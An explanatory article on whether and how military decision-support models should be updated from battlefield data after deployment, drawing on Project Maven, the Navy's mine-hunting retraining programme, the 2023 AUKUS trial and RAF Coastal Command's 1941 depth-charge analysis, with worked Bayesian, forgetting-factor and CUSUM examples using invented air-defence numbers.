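# Updating military decision-support models from field data after deployment

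## What does it mean for a military advisor to learn after deployment?

A military decision-support system is software that gives a commander or staff estimates, warnings or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s and describes the early ones as intricate decision trees that gained expert knowledge over time. Developers have since moved towards machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of relevant data. Someone had to notice and rewrite a hand-written rule that proved wrong in war, but a trained model can learn the correction from new data, even after deployment. It is harder to say whether it should, because the data come from a war and the enemy influences them.

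An advisor of this kind may describe a situation, predict what will happen, recommend an action, or do any combination of these, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An image classifier describes a situation by marking what look like tanks in overhead pictures. A logistics forecaster predicts how much fuel a division will burn next week, or which supply route is likely to fail. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) mentions DEFCON AI, a company that markets a platform on which logisticians can model disruptions and compare ways of resupplying. A third sort of system compares courses of action, meaning alternative plans for the same mission, and estimates how each would turn out. *Architecture of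 an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a design that combines rules with learned models and runs from the first study of the battlefield to the evaluation after the operation. That evaluation produces a record of what happened, which a model could learn from.

These jobs differ greatly in how much can be known in advance. A missile's trajectory follows known physics, but the enemy's next move does not. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated. So an advisor may well enter a war with assumptions that were already poorly supported.

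### Advisors and weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, whereas an advisor leaves those actions to a person. If an advisor labels a civilian truck as an armoured vehicle, harm follows only when a person believes the label and acts on it. The same mistake in an autonomous weapon leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore call the advisor's risk indirect. They also warn that people tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgement (automation bias) and can end up passively approving them.

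US policy makes much the same distinction. The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, define the categories mainly by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets rather than by the technology's sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. A single machine can fall on either side of the distinction, though, depending on its mode. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

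Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a weapon with modified algorithms can need senior approval a second time. An advisor that changes through learning is subject to this rule only if it counts as part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that software which fuses data and selects targets should count as part of the weapon. The argument is timely because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

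### What new data can change

Suppose an advisor helps defend an air base against drones (all the numbers here are invented). It estimates how many drones will get through and warns the duty officer if the estimate is above one. Radar shows 12 drones, and the base can fire two interceptors at each. Its model assumes that each interceptor has a 0.8 probability of hitting, whether or not the other one hits. A drone therefore survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the expected number getting through is 12 × 0.04 = 0.48, and the advisor gives no warning. New data might change this calculation in several places.

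| What changes | Calculation | Expected to get through | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.48 | No |
| The picture: radar now shows 20 drones | 20 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.80 | No |
| A parameter: hit probability falls to 0.6 | 12 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 1.92 | Yes |
| The structure: if one interceptor misses, so does the other | 12 × 0.2 | 2.40 | Yes |
| A limit: hit probability is 0.6, but the advisor warns only above two | 12 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 1.92 | No |

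When radar finds eight more drones, the advisor's estimate rises, but the advisor itself does not change. This is ordinary operation. *Continual Learning in Practice* (Diethe, Borchert and colleagues, 2019), a paper by engineers at Amazon, describes both training and use as compression. Training compresses past data into a compact form, such as the weights of a neural network. In use, the model compresses new data into predictions, and its weights stay the same.

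Lowering the hit probability from 0.8 to 0.6 is a different kind of change, because it alters the advisor's answer to every future raid, including kinds nobody has seen yet. Testers who tried the advisor on raids of 5, 12 and 30 drones have a fair idea of how it will behave with 20. After the parameter changes, each of those tests would give a different result, so testers can no longer rely on the old results to predict the advisor's behaviour. The US Department of Defense (2025) similarly says in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that their configuration changes so quickly that evaluators struggle to generalise from particular tests.

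A structural assumption is a claim about how the world or the enemy works, and it is easier to miss. The model treats the two interceptors as independent. If the enemy has a jammer that defeats both at once, the second shot adds nothing, and 2.4 drones get through on average even though the hit probability of 0.8 is correct. Suppose that field reports record only whether each drone got through, and that the advisor may revise only its hit probability. With a fifth of the drones getting through, it would lower that probability to about 0.55, since 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 0.2. Its forecasts would then be correct for two interceptors per drone. But it would also predict that a third interceptor would bring the number getting through down to about 1.1, when in fact the third would miss as well. The revision would hide the mistaken assumption of independence, and the base would waste interceptors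 as a result.

The threshold for a warning reflects someone's decision that one drone getting through is too many, and no radar record can show that decision to be false. Training on field data could still change the threshold. If duty officers often dismiss warnings when the estimate is just under two drones, a model that learns from their choices could raise the threshold to two, letting the officers' habit change an order. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) assigns such settings to commanders, who should fix the time, place and context in which a system may operate, and prepare their forces to adapt its settings as conditions and their tolerance of risk change. There is a stronger reason to leave legal limits to people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the humans who use a system must comply with the law of war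 and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful.

Real advisors seldom divide into parts as neatly as this one. No single weight in a network that recognises tanks represents a hit probability, and one round of further training can change the network's built-in assumptions about paint, terrain and enemy habits all at once. Objectives and limits are easier to keep separate because people can write them down as settings outside the network. Who may approve an update will depend on which of these parts it changes.

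### Ways of changing the system

The simplest policy is to freeze the model, so that its parameters stay fixed while it receives new pictures and gives new advice. Defense Acquisition (2025), a US magazine for people who buy military equipment, calls this "Learned AI" and distinguishes it from "Learning AI", which continues to change in the operational environment. Frozen models fit the way most organisations handle software, which is to test it at release and then leave it alone. Diethe and colleagues see a critical flaw in this practice, because the data keep changing after release and the tests gradually stop being valid, even though the model has not changed.

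Periodic retraining addresses that flaw by releasing a series of new versions. In the air-base case, analysts would collect a month of reports, re-estimate the hit probability, test the resulting model and release it as a whole. *Train the Trainers* (2026), a proposal for software that would help soldiers give each other mental health support on the battlefield, takes this approach. All learning would happen outside live use, on anonymized data, and the improved language models would arrive with a later version of the system. The designers cite stability and safety, and the approach also suits networks with no outside connection. Someone still has to decide how often to retrain and how far back the data should reach. Diethe and colleagues observe that newer data are generally more relevant, but that in some fields, such as retail, last year's figures may be the better guide. The same might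 be true for an army in its second winter of fighting.

Online updating replaces separate releases with continual revision. The air-base advisor would revise its hit probability after every raid, using a formula that sets how much one more miss changes the figure. British guidance allows for something like this. *Principles into Practice*, a tool produced with the UK's defence science laboratory, includes "online learning capabilities" in its account of the deployment stage. Online updating is faster, but there may be no point at which anyone looks at a finished new version and decides whether to use it.

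Speed alone doesn't distinguish the two methods, however. Diethe and colleagues propose a "zero touch" architecture in which software monitors the incoming data and decides whether to retrain, keep the present model or return to an earlier one. This counts as periodic retraining because the system still produces distinct versions, with a stored copy of each where that is feasible, but it could put a new version into service every night without a person having seen it.

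A newer approach keeps the model's parameters fixed and gives it a growing store of records to consult. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes a design in which the parts that handle sensing, reasoning and action are frozen before deployment, and the system writes what it learns in the field to a separate memory, one item at a time. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests a related idea on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. Its results vary widely by task. Mistral Large scored zero on some tasks without a store and succeeded in most runs with one, but on many other tasks it scored zero either way.

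People can read records one by one and delete the bad ones, which is an advantage, but new records can change a system even when its weights stay the same. A record that a bridge is down describes the current situation. A record that a certain unit's reports overcount tanks by half acts as a parameter, and one that the enemy never attacks without artillery is a structural assumption. The same store may hold all three kinds, so whoever oversees the advisor has to look at how a record affects the advice.

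### Shift and model drift

Shift, which many writers call data drift or concept drift, is a change in the world or the enemy that makes a model's training data unrepresentative. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. Shift can also happen over time. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic successfully began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. In war, the enemy also causes shift on purpose.

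Model drift is a gradual change in the advisor itself, in which an updated model's behaviour moves away from the behaviour that people tested and approved. The term is not used consistently. Resaro, an AI assurance company, uses it for the loss of performance that occurs when the data change, such as when a surveillance model encounters new camouflage. A frozen model can lose performance in this way without changing, so the two ideas need separate names.

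Suppose the enemy attacking the air base fits faster engines to its drones, and interceptors now hit only 60 per cent of the time. A frozen advisor keeps forecasting 0.48 drones and gives no warning. Conditions have shifted, but the advisor's behaviour has not drifted. An advisor with online updating lowers its estimated hit rate from 0.8 towards 0.6 over some weeks and begins to give the warning it should. This advisor has drifted, because it no longer behaves as it did in testing, but the drift has made it better.

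Suppose instead that the enemy has changed nothing, but a fault in the reporting software enters every miss twice. For every 80 hits the advisor records 40 misses instead of 20, and its estimate drifts down towards 0.67 with no shift in the enemy's behaviour. It then predicts that 1.33 drones will get through and gives a false warning. An officer who watched only the parameter would see a similar slow decline in both cases, and would need evidence from outside the model, such as a separate count of the wreckage, to tell them apart.

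## Why not leave the model as delivered, and what do armed forces do now?

The one large advantage of a frozen model is that the version in the field is the version that people tested. But those tests lose their value as weather and terrain change, armies bring in new equipment, and the enemy adapts. Every headquarters that runs the same frozen version also makes the same mistakes, so the errors don't average out, and an enemy who discovers one can exploit it until someone replaces the model.

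### How much accuracy a frozen model loses

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to find objects such as vehicles in imagery. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* traces it to about 2017, when Google did the initial work. Palantir took over after Google declined to renew its contract in 2018. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020. The software scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, soldiers confirmed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

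According to Bloomberg figures relayed in the Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, but Maven's score falls to 30 per cent in snow. If 60 per cent is the score without snow and seven in ten winter pictures show snow (an invented share), Maven's overall winter accuracy would be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39 per cent. The model would have lost about a third of its accuracy between summer and winter without any change to its weights.

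The drop may have occurred because snow hides tanks, in which case soldiers would do worse too, and retraining could not recover what the camera failed to record. Or the developers may have had few snowy pictures to train on, in which case more of them would help. Testing soldiers on the same snowy pictures would show which explanation is right. If they still scored about 84 per cent, the pictures would contain the necessary information and the model would be failing to use it. Without that comparison, the 30 per cent is good evidence that the model did badly in snow, but weaker evidence that an update would fix the problem. The figures also date from early 2024 at the latest, so they describe an older version of Maven than the one in use now.

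Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an earlier accuracy figure of about 80 per cent, from a week after the first combat trials began. Comparing it with the later figure doesn't show a decline, because the earlier one was for people, vehicles and types of building, while the later one was for tanks across various kinds of imagery.

An army could also respond to the snow problem by telling staff to ignore the model in winter and rely on human analysts. This is sensible when the weakness is known and stable, and it is probably quicker than retraining. It works less well when nearly every place is an exception. The US Navy uses underwater drones to look for mines, and in Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection*, Alex Campbell, the Navy's lead at the Defense Innovation Unit (a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology), points out that the seabed in the Red Sea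 looks different from the seabed off Hawaii. If a navy stopped using its model on every unfamiliar seabed, it would often have no model in the places where it most wanted one.

No one can specify a model's limits in advance for something the enemy hasn't invented yet. By the summer of 1942, Germany had begun to fit its submarines, the U-boats, with a receiver that could detect the radar of British patrol aircraft, according to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). After that, a forecast of how many U-boats a patrol would find could be wrong if it relied on the radar's past performance. The radar still worked as designed, but U-boats with the receiver had warning of it. Enemy adaptation is the strongest reason to update a model, because the enemy has every motive to choose changes that the old model handles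 badly.

### Ukraine's records of the war

Ukraine has more reason than most countries to take model updates seriously, and more data to work with. It already uses AI to fly drones at targets, help plan operations and analyse Russian missile attacks, according to Hunder's (2026) Reuters report, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*. The defence ministry founded an AI centre in March 2026. Its head, Danylo Tsvok, wants a single system that would use data from the 1,200-kilometre front to recommend decisions at every level from a frontline unit to strategic command. He predicts a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues, and expects the side that has more data and understands it better to gain the advantage.

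General Christian Freuding, the commander of the German army, told Reuters that the Ukrainians are using data from four years of war, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported. He said an AI system can identify from these data how the enemy acted in similar situations and recommend countermeasures. American officers have been learning from the same war. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, said "this became our laboratory", according to the Kyiv Independent.

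These statements come from officials who are building or buying the systems, and they don't include any measurement of how much the war data improved the advice. Their argument is still a good one, because four years of records show what a real enemy does under fire, which exercises rarely do. But the fighting changed several times over those years. Hunder notes that drones have upended the way the two armies fight and that the two sides now launch thousands of them a day. A model that gave equal weight to all four years would learn partly from battles that neither army would fight the same way again. A large archive is a good place to start, but the faster the war changes, the less useful its old data become and the more the model needs new data.

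Training a model on war data is also different from updating an advisor after deployment. Ukraine's plans clearly involve the first. Tsvok's description does not cover how often engineers would revise the single system once staffs had come to depend on it, or who would approve each revision.

### The depth charges of 1941

One of the best examples of field records correcting a wrong assumption did not involve AI. RAF Coastal Command protected Atlantic convoys and hunted U-boats from the air. In 1941 it formed an operational research section under the physicist Patrick Blackett. The section's scientists, who never numbered more than about 25, studied the records of the command's operations.

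Aircraft attacked U-boats by dropping a line of depth charges, which sank and exploded after a short delay or at a preset depth. The lethal radius was the distance within which an explosion would almost certainly sink a U-boat. According to the Air Ministry, experiments suggested a lethal radius of only 15 to 20 feet for the standard 250-pound charge.

For the first two years of the war, crews usually dropped charges with a one-second delay or a depth setting of 100 to 150 feet. According to Lancaster University's history of the section's work, planners worked out how long a U-boat had between seeing the aircraft and the explosion, and set the charge for the depth it could reach in that time. Their arithmetic was reasonable, but they assumed that the U-boat would see the aircraft early and dive.

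E. J. Williams, another physicist in the section, analysed the attacks made up to August 1941. About 1 per cent had definitely sunk a U-boat, about 2.5 per cent had probably sunk one, and another 15 per cent had caused some damage. Nobody could tell from these dismal results alone why the attacks were failing. Williams also found that in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds.

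Against those U-boats the settings were close to useless. A charge that explodes at 100 feet with a lethal radius of 20 feet cannot destroy a U-boat less than 80 feet below the surface, so it exploded too far beneath the U-boats whose position the crew knew. The charge could reach a U-boat that had dived deep, but by then the crew had lost track of it and was guessing where to aim, and its position became more uncertain with every second.

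Williams estimated that a U-boat at or just below the surface was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for longer. If he meant ten times as likely to be sunk by a well-aimed attack with the right setting, each attack near the surface counts for 10 and each attack on a long-submerged U-boat counts for 1. In every 100 attacks, the 40 near the surface then count for 400 and the other 60 count for 60. By this rough calculation, nearly nine-tenths of the possible sinkings were among the U-boats near the surface, which charges at the old setting could hardly damage.

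One way to fix this was to use a more powerful charge. The chance of catching a U-boat inside the lethal sphere rises with the cube of the radius, so a radius 20 per cent larger would raise the chance of a kill by about 73 per cent (1.2 cubed is about 1.73). That gain was worth having, and the section pressed for better explosives. But a charge exploding at 100 feet would need about five times the lethal radius to reach the surface, which Lancaster University notes was impractical. The other way was to make the charge explode nearer the surface. At 25 feet, with a lethal radius of 20 feet, it would cover depths from 5 to 45 feet.

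Working this out took much less time than acting on it. The same point about surfaced U-boats had appeared in a paper of December 1939, and the Command's own staff knew how much such targets mattered, yet the settings stayed as they were. When Williams wrote, the charges couldn't explode at less than 100 feet, and according to the Air Ministry it took until July 1942 to produce a pistol (the device that sets off the charge) that worked at 25 feet. According to Lancaster University, the Admiralty accepted the argument and the setting came down to 50 feet by the end of 1941, a step missing from the official history's account. The analysts still thought this too deep, partly because errors in the fuses meant that the real depth could be about 65 feet. About eleven months passed between the last attack in Williams's data and the 25-foot pistol.

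The share of attacks on visible U-boats that sank them rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to 7 per cent in the second half of 1942, just after the 25-foot setting arrived, and to about 40 per cent in 1944. Popular accounts tend to credit the new setting with an immediate transformation. HistoryNet, for example, reports that a similar American change, from 75 to 25 feet, made air attacks five times as lethal at once. In the British case, the new depth was probably a large part of the early gain, but the figures can't separate its effect from that of Torpex, a stronger explosive that became available in depth charges in April 1942. The historian Baxter regards the Torpex depth charge as the weapon that finally allowed aircraft to win. The Command had also painted its patrol aircraft white underneath by the end of 1941, so that U-boats would see them later. A better bombsight followed in 1943,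 though crews aiming by eye sank more U-boats than crews who used a sight.

The analysts changed a structural assumption about how U-boats behave, on which the depth setting depended. Counting sinkings would never have shown that this assumption was false. If a modern decision-support model in Coastal Command's headquarters could have revised only the probability that an attack sinks a U-boat, its estimate would have settled after two years of reports at the correct figure of about 1 per cent. It might then have recommended using the aircraft for something else, since each attack took hundreds of flying hours and almost none succeeded. To find the real fault, Williams needed a record of the U-boat's state at the moment of attack, knowledge of how the charge worked, and the idea that the two might not match.

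His data also had no reports of U-boats that spotted an aircraft and dived without its crew ever seeing them, a gap the section knew about. This hardly affected the depth setting, because a crew can't attack a U-boat it hasn't seen, but it would have greatly affected an estimate of how many U-boats a patrol passed over.

The same history describes an early form of what electronic-warfare units now do. A modern aircraft's warning receiver compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of known enemy radars, and specialists have to revise that library when the enemy changes a radar or introduces a new one. Bomber Command had no such software but faced the same problem. Crews reported what they saw of the German defences, sometimes on special forms, while listening equipment detected changes in radar frequency. Analysts combined this constant flow of new data and helped to choose countermeasures.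 The choice was seldom obvious, because a jammer might blind a radar that the Germans barely relied on, and German forces might use its signal to find and destroy the bomber carrying it. The Air Ministry says that committees at Bomber Command and at the ministry settled such questions by judgement after full discussion. When a specialist group took over the work in December 1943, an analyst joined it to help with daily problems.

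### Present practice

Today's programmes differ widely in how far they have got. The table leaves out language models, which raise separate problems.

| Case | What changes | Speed | Approval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Models that find objects in imagery | Unclear | Unclear | In use |
| AUKUS trial, 2023 | Models that detect military vehicles | "Quickly"; no time given | No approver named | Trial |
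| US Navy, Project AMMO | Models that detect mines | Days, down from six months | Accreditation rules apply; approving official unclear | Exercise in 2023, production contracts since |
| German army | A planned advisor on enemy behaviour | Nothing to update yet | Unsettled | Plan |

Maven has the longest record of these. According to Trajectory Magazine, the team planned from the first combat trials to retrain the algorithm periodically, refining it over several months and extending it from small drones to larger ones, satellites and other kinds of data such as radar. Soldiers who confirm or reject the software's suggestions, as they did at Fort Liberty, could also supply labelled examples for the next version. The public figures don't show how much any particular release improved, so Maven is better evidence that a model needs updating than that updating has worked.

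#### The Navy's mine-hunting drones

The firmest numbers on update speed come from the Navy's programme. Its underwater drones scan the seabed with sonar and cameras, and models help sailors tell mines from harmless objects such as fishing traps. Sending a revised model to the drones used to take up to six months. In autumn 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit hired five companies to build prototypes of software for changing, tracking and redeploying the models, according to ExecutiveBiz. The result was Project AMMO, short for Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations.

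The Navy tried the new software at an exercise in autumn 2023. Commander Eli Ford, a manager in the programme, says on the website of Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, that the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats, and returned the updated versions to operators. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported that the time for an update fell by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days.

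Domino Data Lab's own claims vary. Its *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* reports a reduction in retraining time from 12 months to 6 days and in deployment time from 6 months to 6 days. Perhaps the two stages used to overlap, or the company counts from different starting points, but the reduction is large on any of these figures.

If an enemy introduced a new type of mine every four months (an invented rate), a six-month update cycle would leave the drones' models permanently out of date, because each new type would arrive before engineers had finished dealing with the last one. With a six-day cycle, the models would be out of date for about 6 days in every 120, or 5 per cent of the time. That figure assumes that someone finds an example of each new mine straight away, which is optimistic. Faster retraining would not shorten the wait for a first sighting.

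A bad model can reach the fleet in six days as easily as a good one, though. In a statement carried by Verdict, Commander Shaun Lieb credits AMMO with improving the Navy's ability to detect targets, but he gives no detection rate. Domino says that the work met strict accreditation and classification requirements, which implies that somebody checks the models before release, but it doesn't say who does this or what the check involves.

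AMMO has since moved well beyond a demonstration. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported an award for further work on developing, deploying and retraining models, no longer limited to mines. In 2026 the Navy signed a contract worth up to $99.7 million, according to Baird Maritime's *US Navy awards $100m contract for AI-assisted minesweeping system*. The software lets the Navy monitor its models in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. Among the cases here, this is the closest to armed forces retraining models periodically as a routine.

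#### Retraining in flight

The AUKUS trial sounds more radical. In April 2023 more than 70 people from Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS defence partnership, tested drones and ground vehicles on Salisbury Plain in southern England. The drones looked for vehicles including a Challenger 2 tank, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and a former Eastern Bloc armoured vehicle. The three countries also exchanged models and used them on one another's aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) claims several firsts, including live retraining of models in flight. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) describes "live retraining at the edge", meaning close to the sensors rather than in a distant data centre.

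Two governments confirm that the retraining happened, but their wording fits more than one procedure. A computer on the drone may have adjusted the model's weights as pictures came in, which would be online updating. Or a team at the airfield may have labelled pictures of a new vehicle, trained a new version of the model and sent it to an aircraft that was still flying. That would be very fast periodic retraining, and it would give a person a chance to inspect the new version. The British account lends some support to the second reading because it describes teams that developed models together, tested and evaluated them, updated them to include new targets and then shared them.

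Neither government says how long an update took, how accurate the model was before and after it, or who approved it. A bad update would have done little harm in a trial with known vehicles on a British training area, but a unit in combat would need all this information before it allowed updates to an aircraft's target-recognition model during flight.

#### The German plan

General Freuding of Germany wants to train an AI advisor on data from the war in Ukraine and from German exercises, in line with Germany's own operating principles. He says the system would only advise, and would greatly speed up analysis that now takes hundreds of people several days. When he spoke, the army was considering both European and American technology but had not chosen a product. He warned that Germany must keep control of its data, as Mediafax reports.

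The plan would give the advisor data from combat against Russian forces, which German exercises can't supply. But Ukrainian records also reflect what Ukraine's forces had at the time, such as their drones, their ammunition and their shortage of troops. A countermeasure that worked for a Ukrainian brigade might fail for a German one with different equipment, and a Russian commander might also act differently against a German brigade. Adding data from German exercises should help with German equipment and methods, but it can't show how a real enemy would respond to them. The advisor would therefore start with assumptions based on another army's experience, and it would need to be corrected with data from German combat experience as soon as there was any.

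#### Online updating

None of these programmes is confirmed to update an operational advisor online. The Navy trains and deploys distinct models. The AUKUS drones may come closest, depending on how the announcements are read, but that was only in a trial.

This is weak evidence that no army updates its models from field data. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed the systems reported in the United States, Ukraine and Israel, and found it often difficult to establish which technologies a system contains. Outsiders without privileged access also struggle to identify a system's exact role in a particular use of force. If they can't tell what kind of model an army uses, they are unlikely to learn whether its weights changed overnight. The term "learning" adds to the confusion, because people apply it to almost any modern AI system, whether or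 not the system still learns after delivery.

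## How does a model revise an assumption from field reports?

When an assumption is a single number, such as an interceptor's hit probability, revising it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The harder decisions are how much evidence should change the number and how long old evidence should count. With neural networks, training on new data can also erase what the model learned from old data.

Suppose the air base's advisor also recommends how many interceptors to fire at each drone (the numbers are still invented). The commander wants at least a 90 per cent chance of destroying each drone. If each interceptor hits with probability p and the shots are independent, the chance that at least one of n interceptors hits is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The advisor recommends the smallest n that makes this at least 0.9. The developers set p to 0.8 before delivery. One interceptor then gives a chance of only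 0.8 and two give 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, so the advisor recommends two. It would recommend three if p fell below about 0.68, four below 0.54 and five below 0.44.

In its first weeks, the base records the results of 20 engagements, each with one interceptor fired at one drone. Only 9 are hits. A hit rate of 9/20 = 0.45 would require four interceptors, but 20 shots are a small sample, and the developers presumably had a reason for choosing 0.8.

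### The weight of the prior

Bayesian updating combines the developers' estimate with the field results. The advisor starts from a prior, a curve showing how plausible each value of p is. Here the prior is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose height is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). The probability of k hits and m misses in a particular order is p^k × (1 − p)^m. By Bayes' rule, the updated curve is proportional to the prior times this probability, or p^(a+k−1) × (1 − p)^(b+m−1), so the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + m).

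So the update only adds the hits to a and the misses to b. In biology, *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (2019) uses the same arithmetic to model animals that learn from each fight how likely they are to win the next one.

The priors Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but they lead to different advice after the same 20 engagements.

| Prior | Mean before | After 9 hits and 11 misses | Mean after | Interceptors |
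|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | Beta(17, 13) | 0.57 | 3 |
| Beta(80, 20) | 0.80 | Beta(89, 31) | 0.74 | 2 |

The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the field rate, with the prior counting as a + b engagements. Beta(8, 2) counts as 10 engagements and the field reports contain 20, so the new mean is a third of 0.8 plus two-thirds of 0.45, or 0.57. Beta(80, 20) counts as 100, so the field reports get only a sixth of the weight. If interceptors went on hitting 45 per cent of the time, the first advisor would switch to recommending three interceptors after about 5 engagements and the second after about 50. The two would have given identical advice on the day of delivery, so a tester comparing their recommendations would have had to feed both a run of misses to tell them apart.

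The better prior depends on where the 0.8 came from. If the developers fired 100 interceptors at target drones and scored 80 hits, Beta(80, 20) looks like a fair summary of what they knew. But if p were still 0.8, the chance of 9 or fewer hits in 20 would be about 1 in 1,800. Something has almost certainly changed, yet the advisor with the heavy prior still recommends two interceptors.

The update's arithmetic is correct, and 0.74 would be a sensible estimate if all 120 shots were draws from one fixed p. The mistake is to assume that shots at the developers' targets are as informative about this enemy's drones as shots at the drones themselves. The weight of the prior should therefore depend on how similar the tests were to the fighting, as well as on how many tests there were. An analyst who considered each test shot a tenth as informative as a field shot would replace Beta(80, 20) with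 Beta(8, 2).

The mean also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Under Beta(17, 13) there is more than a one in three chance that p is below 0.54, in which case three interceptors would fall short of the commander's standard. To be 90 per cent sure of meeting that standard, the base would have to fire four. Whether to plan on the average or a cautious estimate depends on how the commander weighs a spare interceptor against a drone that gets through, and field data can't settle that.

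### Forgetting factors

Even if an advisor starts with a weak prior, after enough reports in a long war its estimate becomes nearly as hard to change as if its developers had frozen it. After 1,000 engagements at a hit rate of 0.8, a Beta(8, 2) prior becomes Beta(808, 202), and another 20 engagements with just 9 hits would lower the mean only from 0.80 to 0.79.

A forgetting factor, written λ, prevents this by making old results fade. After each engagement the advisor calculates

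new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. With λ = 0.95, one miss takes an estimate of 0.8 down to 0.76. With λ = 0.99 it takes it down to 0.792. Each further engagement multiplies the weight of every earlier result by λ, so in the long run the estimate rests on the equivalent of 1/(1 − λ) engagements, which is 20 in the first case and 100 in the second. Statisticians call this an exponentially weighted moving average. Medical statisticians have used it too, and *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* lists a version for monitoring patients' survival times.

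Suppose the enemy introduces a faster drone and the true p drops immediately from 0.8 to 0.4. At the new p, the right number of interceptors is five. After k engagements, the expected estimate of p is 0.4 + 0.4 × λ^k, which is within 0.05 of the true value once λ^k is 1/8 or less.

| | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements until the expected estimate is within 0.05 of the truth | 41 | 207 |
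| Engagements until it implies three interceptors | 7 | 35 |
| Engagements until it implies five | 47 | 236 |
| Random variation while p stays at 0.8 (standard deviation) | 0.064 | 0.028 |

Until the advisor stops recommending two interceptors per drone, 36 per cent of the new drones (0.6 × 0.6) get through, rather than the 4 per cent its own figures imply. This is a strong argument for λ = 0.95, which adjusts faster. But as the last row shows, when nothing has changed, chance alone would push that estimate below 0.68 roughly 4 or 5 per cent of the time, and the base would then fire an unnecessary third interceptor at each drone. With λ = 0.99 this would almost never happen.

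The best λ depends on how many engagements pass before the enemy changes something. A base that fires 200 interceptors a month has 41 engagements in about six days, while one that fires ten a month takes four months, by which time the enemy may have changed drones again. Pooling reports from several bases would help if they face the same drones and fire the same interceptors.

Late reports complicate this a little. Diethe and colleagues include a component in their architecture that matches incoming data with results that arrive later or from another source, and they warn that streaming data can also arrive out of order. If the advisor applied the formula in order of arrival, a report of a March engagement that arrived in May would count as its most recent evidence, so it should weight results by the date of the engagement instead. For models that need whole records rather than a running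 average, the same architecture keeps a limited sample of past data, weighted exponentially towards recent points.

### Detecting a change

A forgetting factor discards old evidence at the same rate in quiet months and in the week a new drone appears. A model would do better to learn slowly while the hit rate is stable and quickly once it has changed, which requires a way to detect the change. One of the oldest methods is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Hospitals use it to notice when a ward's or a surgeon's results get worse. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives a version for outcomes that are either successes or failures, which can be used unchanged for interceptors because each one either hits or misses.

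The base first picks two miss rates, the normal one (0.2) and a higher one that it would urgently want to know about (0.6). Each result's score is the natural logarithm of its probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. A miss scores ln(0.6/0.2) = +1.10, and a hit scores ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69. The advisor keeps a running total of the scores, resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as 5.

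As long as most shots hit, the total stays at or near zero. If the next eight results are miss, miss, hit, miss, miss, hit, miss, miss, the total goes 1.10, 2.20, 1.50, 2.60, 3.70, 3.01, 4.11, 5.21, and the alarm goes off at the eighth engagement. Two or three misses in a row would not have set it off, nor would a few misses scattered among many hits.

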